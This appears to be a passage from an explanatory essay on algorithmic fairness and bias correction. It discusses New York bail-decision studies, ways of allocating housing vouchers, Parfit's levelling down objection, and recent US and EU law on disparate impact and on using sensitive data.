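Whether AuFair leaves the decision to the person depends on what counts as deciding. Agencies already limit their officials' discretion with general rules, such as an income limit for vouchers, and nobody would say a computer makes those decisions. If experienced officials read and approve AuFair's rules, they have arguably decided a whole type of case in advance. This is probably the best defence of the method, and it works only because the rules are short and readable.

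But when a case fits a rule, no official looks at the applicant and asks whether the rule makes sense this time, so a person no longer decides the case in the ordinary sense of the word. This matters most for unfavourable rules. A divorced applicant with a high-school education could lose a voucher without anyone having read the rest of the file.

An agency could keep only the rules that grant vouchers automatically and leave every refusal to an official. But when vouchers are scarce, each automatic grant leaves fewer for the families whose cases still go to an official. The agency could also show officials what the rule recommends and let them override it. Officials would then keep every decision, but the fall in bias from 0.18 to 0.04 assumes that nobody overrides a rule.

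## Correcting prediction mistakes instead of group gaps

AuFair's users have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups. Some economists instead define the desired decision as the one an official would make with an accurate estimate of the outcome, so a correction only has to fix wrong estimates.

One advantage of such a correction is that officials have their own reason to accept it. A judge who detains people to make sure they return to court gains nothing by detaining someone who would have returned anyway, so the judge can accept the correction without first being persuaded that it is fairer.

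Removing mistakes may also narrow gaps. If judges exaggerate the danger of releasing Black defendants, as the evidence from Miami and Philadelphia suggests, then accurate estimates would lead them to release more Black defendants, even without a target for equality. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) argue that judges release many high-risk people while jailing many low-risk ones, and that this harms disadvantaged groups most. Accuracy won't close every gap, though, because groups can differ in their actual risk.

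### New York's judges and a model of risk

The best-known evidence comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested there between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict from a defendant's file, without using race, whether the defendant would miss a court date if released. New York law required judges to consider only this risk.

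The judges often disagreed with the model. They released 48.5% of the defendants it ranked as the riskiest 1%, who had a predicted 62.6% chance of missing court. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, and 62.7% were linked to other new crimes.

The judges may have known the risk and accepted it, so these figures don't prove that they predicted badly. To separate the two explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones. Which judge hears a case in New York depends mostly on who is working that shift, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. If both kinds of judge also rank defendants by risk as the model does, a strict judge should detain everyone a lenient judge would, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release.

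This comparison also avoids the problem of selective labels. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 similar cases, and the lenient judge releases 90 people while the strict one releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are on record, and remove the ten with the highest predicted risk. The outcomes of the remaining 80 show what a strict judge guided by the model would have achieved. The researchers can compare these with the outcomes of the strict judge's own 80 without guessing what anyone in jail would have done if released.

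Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed more defendants than the most lenient group. All of these extra detainees could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. Compared with the most lenient group, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. By detaining people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction while jailing only an extra 6.3%, or a 32.9% reduction while jailing the same extra 13.0%.

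The comparison would be misleading if lenient judges were especially good at spotting high-risk defendants in the courtroom, because the people they released would then be unusually safe. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found none.

### What a better ranking could achieve

The researchers also simulated a court that ranked all defendants by predicted risk. This court would release some people whom the judges had jailed, so this time the jailed defendants' missing outcomes matter. The researchers filled in those outcomes with the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released.

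In the published version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated that the ranking could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates. These are upper limits because they assume that the court always follows the ranking. They could also be too optimistic if the judges saw information missing from the data, although the working paper reports broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about that information. A national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties showed a similar pattern.

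Omitting a payoff, such as a judge's concern about violence, seems to matter little here. A model trained only to predict missed court dates still reduced every other type of crime in the simulation, including the most violent. A model trained to predict murder, rape and robbery could have cut those crimes by 57.3% without detaining more people.

The claim about racial gaps needs qualification. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, reports that the researchers constrained the ranking so that Black and Hispanic people could not make up a larger share of those jailed than of all defendants. With this limit, missed court dates fell by 23.0% instead of 24.7%.

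So the smaller gap came from the limit, and is not evidence that accuracy alone makes decisions more equal. But the result does show how much room the judges' mistakes left for improvement, since a court could have met this standard of equality and still kept about 93% of the gain.

### What the judges seemed to get wrong

A court can use a ranking to decide whom to detain without learning where the judges went wrong. To study the judges' mistakes, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. They then ranked defendants by how likely a judge was to release them, and simulated a court that followed this ranking.

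This "predicted judge" did much better than the real judges, which is surprising because it was trained only on their decisions and had no information about what they saw in court. If judges usually had good reasons for departing from their own habits, the predicted judge should have done worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever causes these departures, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, is mostly noise.

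The result doesn't mean that every departure is a mistake. The model combines many judges, so some of its advantage may come from averaging out their differences, much as the average of several people's guesses often beats a typical guess. A judge's private information could also help in some cases but hurt in more.

A second diagnosis is easier for a judge to act on. In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2019) attributes much of the model's advantage to judges giving too much weight to the current charge, which he calls "Current Offense Bias". He compares it to availability bias, which is judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The current charge is hard to ignore because it is the reason for the hearing. A judge with this bias will tend to jail people with serious charges but a good record of attending court, and release people with minor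 charges but a bad record.

Officials can remember a diagnosis this short, and lawmakers can turn it into a rule. In 2017, for example, Maryland told its courts not to base the amount of bail primarily on the current charge.

The diagnosis has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out that Kleinberg and colleagues gave it only two brief sentences. A judge may also have a legitimate reason to be strict about serious charges. If releasing someone accused of a violent crime could do more harm, the judge may detain that person at a lower level of risk, which would be a choice about aims rather than a bad prediction.

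### A test that allows for the judge's aims

Rambachan's test allows for such choices. The analyst lists the facts that may affect a judge's aims, such as the defendant's race and age. The test then allows the judge to be harsher or more lenient, by any amount, towards young Black defendants than towards older white ones. Everything else on file, such as earlier missed court dates, can affect only the judge's estimate of risk. The judge may also have any amount of private information about risk.

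Rambachan defines a systematic prediction mistake as a pattern of decisions that no judge with accurate estimates could have made, given any aims and private information within these limits.

The test works because a judge with fixed aims has a single cut-off for defendants of the same race and age, much like the judges in Valera and colleagues' model. If the judge's estimates are accurate, the average risk of any type of released defendant can't be above the cut-off, and the average risk of any type of detained defendant can't be below it. So, among people of the same race and age,

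highest risk among released types ≤ lowest risk among detained types

Here a "type" is a set of defendants with similar files, and its risk is the share who would miss court. A judge who breaks this rule has ranked defendants in the wrong order. The judge's private information cannot explain this mistake, because it would have helped the judge keep the riskier people in jail.

Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have missed court, but the records of more lenient judges limit how many could have. Suppose a judge hears the cases of 100 low-risk defendants and releases 80, of whom 4 miss court. More lenient judges release 95 of every 100 similar defendants, of whom 7 miss court. Even if the other 5 would all have missed court, that makes at most 12 in every 100. Since 4 of the first judge's 12 are among the defendants released, at most 8 of the 20 detained, or 40%, would have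 missed court.

Now suppose the same judge releases some high-risk defendants of the same race and age, and 45% of them miss court. The judge has released these defendants while detaining others with a risk of at most 40%. Detaining more of the riskier defendants and releasing more of the less risky ones would serve the judge's own aims better, wherever the cut-off is.

Real case files contain too many combinations of facts to compare one by one. Even with every fact reduced to yes or no, the New York data had 134,062 combinations, with about four cases each. Rambachan therefore trained a model on other judges' cases and used it to sort defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. The test then compared people the judge released from the five riskier bands with people the judge detained from the five safer ones.

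Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. The table shows how many failed after a correction for running many tests at once.

| Facts that may affect the judge's aims | Judges who failed |
|---|---|
| None | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Race | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Race and age | 20% (5 of 25) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% (8 of 25) |

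The last row bears on the objection about serious charges. The analysis still found mistakes when it allowed for judges being stricter about felonies, though the split between felonies and misdemeanours is a crude measure of how serious a charge is.

The main estimate, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes, comes from five of the busiest judges, and the other 240 in the data may be better or worse. It is a minimum because the test can be too weak to detect a judge's mistakes. A judge who fails the test may also have a legitimate aim that the analyst left out, such as sparing parents of young children from jail even when they are more likely to miss court.

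In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) repeated the test with a broader outcome that also counted new arrests. At least 64% of the judges then failed. But New York told judges to consider only missed court dates, so a judge who obeyed could fail the broader test without having made a mistake.

### Correcting only the extreme cases

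For every judge who failed before the correction for multiple tests, the largest violation involved the two safest or the two riskiest bands. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the middle bands, every judge passed.

The judges seem to underreact to the differences between very safe and very risky defendants. One of Rambachan's examples shows how to measure this. Suppose the true risks are 20% and 80%, but a judge believes they are 33% and 67%. The true odds are 1/4 and 4, which differ by a factor of 16. The judge's odds are 1/2 and 2, which differ by a factor of 4. Dividing 4 by 16 gives 0.25, and any value below 1 means the judge underreacts. Wherever the New York data were informative enough to tell, the estimates were below 1. Judges could produce this pattern by focusing too much on the current charge, which leaves less attention for the rest of the file.

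Black defendants accounted for 75% of the largest violations when race and age could affect the judge's aims, and 93% when race and felony charges could. Correcting these violations would mean releasing more of the safest Black defendants but also detaining more of the riskiest, so it would not necessarily narrow the racial gap in detention.

The pattern also suggests where a model could help. Rambachan simulated replacing judges with a statistical rule and scored the results on two kinds of mistake, detaining people who would have returned to court and releasing people who would not. Because some outcomes are unknown, the scores are for the worst case consistent with the data.

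Replacing the judges' decisions only at the extremes of risk, where they made systematic mistakes, was never worse than leaving the judges alone, and improved the score by up to 20%. Replacing all their decisions had mixed results, and lowered the score by up to 25% for some weightings of the two costs. Rambachan and Ludwig found that even for judges who had failed the test, replacing all decisions did not help or did harm over a wide range of weightings.

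The likely reason is that judges have information that the model lacks. In the middle bands, the file doesn't clearly favour either decision, so a judge's impression of the defendant may help. At the extremes, the file is much more informative, and judges make too little use of it.

If a court wants judges to keep making every decision, this supports giving them advice only in extreme cases. The Bureau of Justice Assistance describes a similar proposal from Kleinberg and colleagues, a warning that appears when a defendant's risk is above a level chosen by the court. The simulations can't show how judges would respond to such a warning.

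These two studies use the same New York records, so they do not independently confirm each other. The records also predate New York's substantial changes to its bail rules in 2019, and the judges' mistakes may have changed since then.

### Finding a bias that nobody has named

The current charge is recorded, so an analyst can easily check how much weight judges give it. A defendant's appearance is harder to study because analysts don't know in advance which features judges react to. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), a later paper by Ludwig and Mullainathan, offers a way to find those features.

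The two economists used mugshots and detention decisions from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to train a neural network to predict from the photograph alone whether a judge would detain the person. The face accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Some of that variation could also be predicted from the file, since a photograph also shows a person's approximate age and sex.

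The network was a black box. It could predict decisions from thousands of pixels, but nobody could read off which features mattered. Ludwig and Mullainathan turned it into a hypothesis that people can state as follows:

1. They trained a second model to generate realistic faces, then gradually altered each face in the direction that most changed its predicted chance of detention.
2. They showed people pairs of these images, one with a high predicted chance and one with a low chance, and asked them to describe the difference. Many said that one face looked better groomed.
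3. They asked other people to rate real mugshots for grooming, and checked whether the ratings predicted the judges' actual decisions. Judges detained well-groomed defendants less often.
4. They repeated the process while holding grooming constant, which produced a second feature. Judges also detained people with fuller, heavier faces less often.

The third step matters most, because people can find a convincing description for almost any pair of pictures, and checking the description against real decisions can show that it is wrong. Race and other demographic facts did not explain the two features, and neither did features already known from psychology, such as how trustworthy a face looks.

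This is only evidence of what correlates with judges' decisions. A judge may be reacting to something related to grooming, such as signs of homelessness or drug use. Reacting to a face also isn't always a prediction mistake. If badly groomed defendants miss court more often, a judge who notices this could be predicting accurately, though many people would object to jailing someone for it. The hypothesis does give judges something specific to watch for, which a list of pixel weights can't do.

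### When the outcome itself is biased

All of this work on prediction mistakes uses recorded outcomes to determine who was right. The most serious objection is that those records may be biased too.

Arrests are the usual example, because they stand in for crimes that nobody can observe directly. Suppose 20% of each of two groups would commit a crime if released, but the police catch 60% of the offenders in one group and 40% in the other. The records will show new arrests for 12% of the first group and 8% of the second. A model trained on these records will rate the first group as 50% riskier. A judge who correctly treats the groups alike will appear to be making mistakes, and correcting those apparent mistakes will create a gap between the groups.

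Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that historical criminal justice data reflect the biases of institutions and society. Leaving race out of a model doesn't remove these biases, because facts such as age and ZIP code are correlated with race. Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones, for example. Leaving out a group characteristic can also introduce an error. They cite evidence that a model that treats women like men can overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

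This objection applies less to the main New York results because they use missed court dates, which do not depend on the police making another arrest. But someone may miss court because they couldn't get time off work or find childcare. Even when the model predicts such an absence accurately, a text message or a bus ticket might prevent it for much less money than jail.

Rambachan's test is also partly protected against biased policing, at least in the versions that let race affect the judge's aims, because these compare defendants only with others of the same race. If biased policing inflated every Black defendant's recorded risk by the same proportion, their ranking by risk would stay the same. The protection fails if policing also varies within a racial group. For example, a Black defendant from a heavily patrolled neighbourhood may have a longer record and a higher chance of a new arrest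 than an equally law-abiding Black defendant from somewhere else. The finding that 64% of judges make mistakes counts new arrests, so it is more vulnerable to this problem than the 20% estimate.

Prejudice can also affect a correctly recorded outcome. In the housing example, landlords' reluctance leaves protected applicants less likely to find a home than others who receive the same decision. An agency that gave vouchers to the applicants most likely to find a home with one would therefore favour the other group, even if its predictions were accurate. If it instead predicted how much a voucher would improve each applicant's chances, it would find the same benefit for everyone and have no reason to prefer either group.

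## What should count as the desired decision

An agency that knows exactly how much a voucher would help each applicant still has to decide whom to help. The choice seemed easy in the earlier example because a voucher added the same 60 points to everyone's chance of finding a home. When vouchers help one group more than another, the agency has to allocate them differently depending on whether it wants equal decisions, equal outcomes or the largest number of applicants to find homes.

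### Ways to hand out 800 vouchers

Suppose 1,000 protected applicants and 1,000 others apply to an agency that has 800 vouchers. The agency gives vouchers to 30% of the protected applicants and 50% of the others. Of the protected applicants, 60% of those with a voucher find a home, as do 10% of those without one. For the others, these rates are 80% and 20%. So 25% of protected applicants find a home (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), compared with 50% of the others.

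The table shows what would happen if the agency kept the same 800 vouchers but followed a different standard.

| Standard | Vouchers, others | Vouchers, protected | Housed, others | Housed, protected | Total homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current decisions | 50% | 30% | 50% | 25% | 750 |
| Equal decisions | 40% | 40% | 44% | 30% | 740 |
| Equal outcomes | 27% | 53% | 36% | 36% | 727 |
| Most people housed | 80% | 0% | 68% | 10% | 780 |

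The figures for equal outcomes take a little algebra. If p is the share of the others who get a voucher, the share of protected applicants who get one is 0.8 − p, because the groups are the same size. The outcomes match when

0.2 + 0.6p = 0.1 + 0.5(0.8 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.27.

The last row follows because a voucher adds 60 points for other applicants but 50 for protected applicants. An agency that estimated everyone's chances correctly and cared only about the number of homes would give protected applicants no vouchers. Fixing prediction mistakes would therefore move this agency further from equality. Equal outcomes would mean 53 fewer homes than the maximum, or about 7%.

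Different numbers can reverse this conflict. If a voucher added 70 points for protected applicants, an agency that wanted to fill the most homes would give them all 800 vouchers. In *Learning fairer interventions*, He, Burghardt and colleagues (2022) used a causal model to choose whom to help. They found that fairness and total benefit often conflicted, but in some circumstances giving preference to a protected group greatly increased the total.

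The example also exaggerates the conflict by treating everyone in a group alike. In practice, some protected applicants would gain more from a voucher than some unprotected applicants, so even an agency that counted only homes would probably help people in both groups.

### Compensating for unfairness elsewhere

Suppose landlords' prejudice explains the whole difference between the groups' success rates. Equal decisions would then leave a 14-point gap between the rates at which the two groups get homes. Closing that gap would mean giving protected applicants vouchers almost twice as often as other applicants. The argument for doing so is that landlords' prejudice would otherwise help determine who benefits from public money.

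The argument against moving from equal decisions to equal outcomes is that it burdens the wrong people. It takes vouchers away from 127 families who have discriminated against nobody, while the landlords lose nothing. The extra vouchers also help only the families who find a willing landlord. With 527 vouchers in the protected group instead of 400, the number of protected families who hold a voucher but find no home rises from 160 to 211.

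A defender of compensation can answer both points. Nobody owned the 127 vouchers beforehand, and an applicant for something scarce has a claim to fair consideration, not to a particular chance of success. As for the families whom landlords turn away, the agency has to act before anyone knows who they will be. Every protected applicant risks meeting a prejudiced landlord and gets a better chance of a voucher in return.

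The opponent will say that the families were not considered fairly, because some of those refused would have received a voucher if they had belonged to the other group. This objection is decisive for anyone who thinks that group membership should never count against an individual, but not for someone who thinks it matters why group membership counts and whether the policy expresses contempt for anyone.

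Part of this disagreement is about why inequality matters. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, distinguishes Telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, from Deontic egalitarians, who think it is unjust, where injustice involves wrongdoing. A Telic egalitarian has a reason to close the gap in homes whatever caused it, with any available tool. A Deontic egalitarian has to ask who did wrong, and the complaint is then against the landlords unless the agency has a duty to protect applicants from them. A public housing agency plausibly has such a duty, but the case is weaker for a private lender whose borrowers face discrimination from employers.

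Even for a Telic egalitarian, compensation is second best. If landlords treated protected applicants like everyone else, 800 vouchers split equally would house 44% of each group, or 880 people in all, provided there were enough flats. That is 153 more people than compensation can house. So an agency has a strong reason to try enforcing the law against landlords or helping families search. Compensation is easiest to defend where those efforts have failed or would take years.

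### Biases that cancel out

Now suppose officials already give vouchers to 53% of protected applicants and 27% of other applicants, but only because they dislike the second group. Landlords have the opposite prejudice, so 36% of each group find a home. Ravishankar and colleagues simulated biases that cancelled in this way and wrote that no corrections were necessary. That conclusion follows from a standard based only on the gap in outcomes.

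However, the biases cancel out for groups but not for individual families. If officials refuse a family a voucher out of dislike, the landlords' preference raises its chance of finding a home without one from 10% to 20%, but with a voucher its chance would have been 80%. The family can also object to the official's hostility, whatever its chances of a home. If that hostility is what makes discrimination wrong, as many philosophers believe, a landlord's opposite prejudice doesn't make the official's refusal acceptable.

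The best reply is that if the agency makes its officials impartial and changes nothing else, both groups receive vouchers at a rate of 40%, and the number of protected families with a home falls from 364 to 300. Those 64 families lose their homes because landlords are prejudiced against them, and the officials' better motives would be little comfort to them.

This reply gives the agency a reason to keep the rates, but not to excuse the officials. The agency could condemn their conduct and adopt 27% and 53% as an open policy, citing landlords' behaviour as the reason. Applicants could then challenge the policy, and the agency could drop it when landlords changed. The officials' dislike would not adjust in this way. If landlords started to treat everyone as they now treat the others, and the officials carried on as before, 52% of protected applicants and 36% of the others would find homes.

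### Levelling down

The agency could also equalise outcomes by giving vouchers to 83 of the other families instead of 500, and leaving 417 vouchers unused. Families in both groups would then have a 25% chance of finding a home. No protected family would gain anything, and 250 fewer of the other families would find a home. Yet the gap between the groups would be zero, as it is when 36% of each group find a home.

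Parfit used cases like this to argue against Telic egalitarianism, in what he called the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must make things better in one respect, even when the change benefits nobody and harms many. Most people find this hard to accept.

Egalitarians can reply that "better in one respect" does not mean "better overall". Someone who values both equality and homes can think that the 250 lost homes matter far more than the equality gained. Parfit later accepted, in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, that this position is not absurd. He thought his objection had considerable force but accepted that it was not decisive.

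In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that the levelling down objection assumes a "person-affecting" view, and he attacks that view. Roughly, it holds that nothing can be better or worse unless it is better or worse for someone. Many people reject this in other contexts. For example, they think it is bad if a torturer enjoys a long and happy retirement, even if this harms nobody.

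Another reply is that inequality hurts those who have less. Parfit answered that a person is not worse off merely because strangers have, unknown to that person, become better off. The reply still has some force in housing, where families compete for the same flats. If the agency withdrew 417 vouchers from the other families, protected families might find it easier to rent. But because the change would then benefit someone, it would not be a pure case of levelling down.

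These replies help a person who weighs equality against other things, but not an algorithm whose only moral objective is equality. None of the penalties Ravishankar and colleagues use depends on how many people find homes.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a normal result of how developers enforce fairness. Most measures require two rates to be equal without specifying how high they should be, so a model can satisfy demographic parity by approving everyone or no one. Developers usually choose the most accurate model among the fair ones. Equalising the rates loses the least accuracy when only the least confident predictions change in both groups, so that doubtful cases are approved in the group with the lower rate and refused in the other, which levels that group down. Raising the lower rate all the way to the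 higher one would mean overturning predictions made with more confidence, which would reduce accuracy further.

Their main example is an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can start by flagging more borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can close the rest of the gap only by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk. This finds no additional cancers in Black patients and leaves some white patients undiagnosed.

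Lowering a group's rate is more defensible when supply is fixed, because a voucher that one family doesn't get can go to another. But if a correction only tells officials to be stricter with one group, and nobody reassigns the vouchers this frees, the result is the same as in the cancer example.

One way to rule this out is to replace equality with Parfit's Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. An agency that held this view would never prefer to leave vouchers unused. In the example, it would favour protected applicants if each point added to their chances counted more than 1.2 times (60/50) as much as a point for the others. Whether it should count that much is debatable, because protected applicants have worse prospects, but a family that ends up homeless is equally badly off in either group.

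Another option, from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), is to combine equality with a baseline for each group, so that the agency can't achieve equality by levelling down. If the baseline is each group's current rate of finding homes, the agency has to raise protected applicants to 50%, which would take 500 more vouchers. With only 800 vouchers, it can't transfer any, because each transfer would put the other applicants below their baseline. The rule would then protect an advantage that the agency's bias may have created.

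### What the law allows

Under American law, treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic is disparate treatment. The Fair Housing Act covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, according to a proposed rule from the federal housing department (HUD, 2026). The Act protects members of majority groups too, so a correction that adds to an application's log-odds because of the applicant's race is an obvious target for a lawsuit.

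A public agency also has to comply with the Constitution. Courts let a government use race only as a narrowly tailored means to a compelling interest, and the Supreme Court has long held that remedying discrimination in society at large is not one. So an agency that used race to offset landlords' prejudice would probably lose in court, however strong its moral case. The Court may be getting stricter. Raw Story's *Supreme Court's 'catchy' ruling may signal 'death' of a key right* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the legal writer Mark Joseph Stern, reports that an unsigned 6–3 order in June 2026 declared the Constitution "colorblind" for the first time.

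Even if an agency leaves race out of the correction, a court may still find that it discriminated intentionally if it chose a substitute, such as a postcode, because the substitute tracks race. It is probably safer to use group data to find a problem and then change a rule for everyone. For example, the agency could drop a requirement that excludes many applicants from protected groups and has little to do with who needs a voucher.

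Disparate-impact law has given organisations a reason to look for such requirements. It applies to neutral policies that harm a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers these cases, according to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*.

The federal government is now trying to end disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281 directs agencies to eliminate it as far as possible because equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes" (quoted in Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026)). This comes close to officially rejecting equal outcomes as a standard. The Justice Department removed its disparate-impact provisions in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory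 Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Transportation Department announced a similar step in June 2026 (Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026)), and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported one by the Education Department in July.

The law on housing is less settled. In January 2026, HUD proposed to delete its disparate-impact rules and leave the matter to the courts, but it can't undo the 2015 ruling by changing its own regulations. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts that the protection would survive but become harder to enforce. NFHA (2026), a fair housing group, reported in September that 14 state attorneys general had promised to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.

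Credit law has explicitly allowed lenders to help disadvantaged groups through special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans designed for people whom ordinary lending serves badly. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) explains that a federal rule in effect since 21 July 2026 restricts these programmes for for-profit lenders and removes disparate impact from the credit regulations. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, written for consumer lawyers, concludes that for-profit lenders can hardly offer such programmes any more. It also describes a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., to overturn the rule, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports another by a civil rights group.

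The European Union has made it easier to use sensitive data to correct bias. Its data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not age or sex. The AI Act originally let only the developers of high-risk AI systems process such data to correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. It describes bias correction as a substantial public interest, and gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits and could shut some groups out of public services.

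The new Article 4a, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, allows the processing only where it is strictly necessary and sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them, for example with pseudonyms.
- It controls and documents who has access.
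- It does not let other parties have the data.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed them.

These conditions suit an audit better than a permanent correction. If a correction puts a weight on S, the agency must know every new applicant's group for as long as it uses the correction, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data. The article also concerns AI systems, so it may not help an agency that has none and wants to study its officials' past decisions. An agency that is allowed to process someone's ethnicity is also not necessarily allowed to treat that person differently because of it, which depends on separate equality law.

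Article 4a does not require the newly included organisations to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the duties for many of these systems have been postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Who should set the standard

Analysts now often set much of the standard without appearing to. An analyst who chooses the outcome, decides which group to code as 1 and puts a weight of 0.99 on the gap has already settled several of these moral questions. Analysts have no special authority to settle them, and a housing official who receives the finished correction may not notice that anyone made a choice.

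Leaving the choice to individual officials would be worse in one way, because an applicant's chances would then depend on the moral views of the official who handled the case. Legislatures have a better claim to decide because they answer to voters, can hear from both groups, and already set such standards, as New York did when it told judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date. They can also provide more vouchers, which is the only way to help one group in the example without taking vouchers from the other.

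An elected body can still treat a minority unfairly, so courts and the people affected need ways to challenge its choice. The body also needs to understand what it is choosing, and it would learn more from a table like the one above, with the number of homes and the losses for each group, than from a request to pick between "demographic parity" and "equal opportunity".

Researchers sometimes suggest asking the public instead. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate the fairness of imaginary programs that detect cancer in two racial groups. In one question, a program trained only on the first group was right 88% of the time, and one trained only on the second was right 78%. Participants then rated three combined programs, with accuracies of 88% for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% for one and 78% for the other.

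Participants preferred equal accuracy when they saw no difference between the groups' separate programs or had no information about those programs. When they saw a difference, they tended to rate the program that preserved it as fairer, although one of the alternatives would have helped the second group without harming the first. They may have doubted that such a program was possible, or thought that the difference reflected how hard the cancers were to detect.

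This is weak guidance for a housing agency. The researchers recruited participants through a university's computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, so the sample was not typical of the people who apply for vouchers. The paper is also inconsistent about a key result. According to the abstract, participants were more willing to preserve a difference that matched an imbalance in the training data, but according to the introduction, they found differences less acceptable when they attributed these to the data.

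People's views of a gap likely depend on what they think caused it. Someone who believes prejudiced officials produced the 50% and 30% voucher rates will probably want a different remedy from someone who believes the two groups applied with different needs. Whoever sets the standard will want to know which explanation is true, and can't learn that from the rates alone.

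## Whether a gap can be traced to human judgement

Two housing agencies can arrive at the same voucher rates in different ways. Suppose the first gives vouchers to 60% of applicants who have waited more than a year and 10% of those who have waited less, whatever group they belong to. If 40% of protected applicants and 80% of other applicants have waited more than a year, then 30% of protected applicants receive a voucher (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1), compared with 50% of other applicants (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1). The second agency has the same rates, but its officials ignore waiting time and refuse more protected applicants because they dislike them.

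Economists call a comparison of decision rates a benchmark test. Analysts usually improve it by adding controls, which means comparing only people whose files are alike in other respects. An analyst who controlled for waiting time would find no gap at the first agency and a 20-point gap at the second.

But the analyst may lack a control that matters. If the data didn't include waiting time, the first agency would look as biased as the second. This is omitted-variable bias, and it is likely wherever officials have information that the analyst doesn't.

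An analyst can also control for too much. Under redlining, American lenders refused loans in neighbourhoods with many racial minority residents. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that an analyst who compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because the lenders used the neighbourhood to discriminate. Controlling for waiting time could hide discrimination in the same way if the agency had at first advertised its waiting list only in areas where few protected applicants lived.

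Both problems affect the bail records from New York City. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) studied 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between 2008 and 2013. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. The gap was 6.8 percentage points among cases from the same courtroom and shift, and it fell to 5.2 points after controls for the charges and the defendant's record. The part due to the judges could be smaller than 5.2 points if they also saw warning signs that the data omit, or larger if they gave too much weight to charges that Black defendants face more often.

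### Becker's outcome test

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the outcomes of favourable decisions instead of how often each group receives them. Suppose a lender approves white applicants who have at least a 70% chance of repaying but requires at least an 80% chance for minority applicants. Minority borrowers who only just qualify will then repay more often than white borrowers who only just qualify. An analyst can look for this difference without knowing what the lender saw in each file.

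The test's weakness is that loan records show how often all of a group's borrowers repaid, including those far above the bar. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with police searches. Suppose some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance, while for Black drivers the chances are 1% and 50%. If officers can tell these drivers apart and search anyone with at least a 10% chance, they will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. Under the outcome test, they would appear to search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although they use the same bar for everyone.

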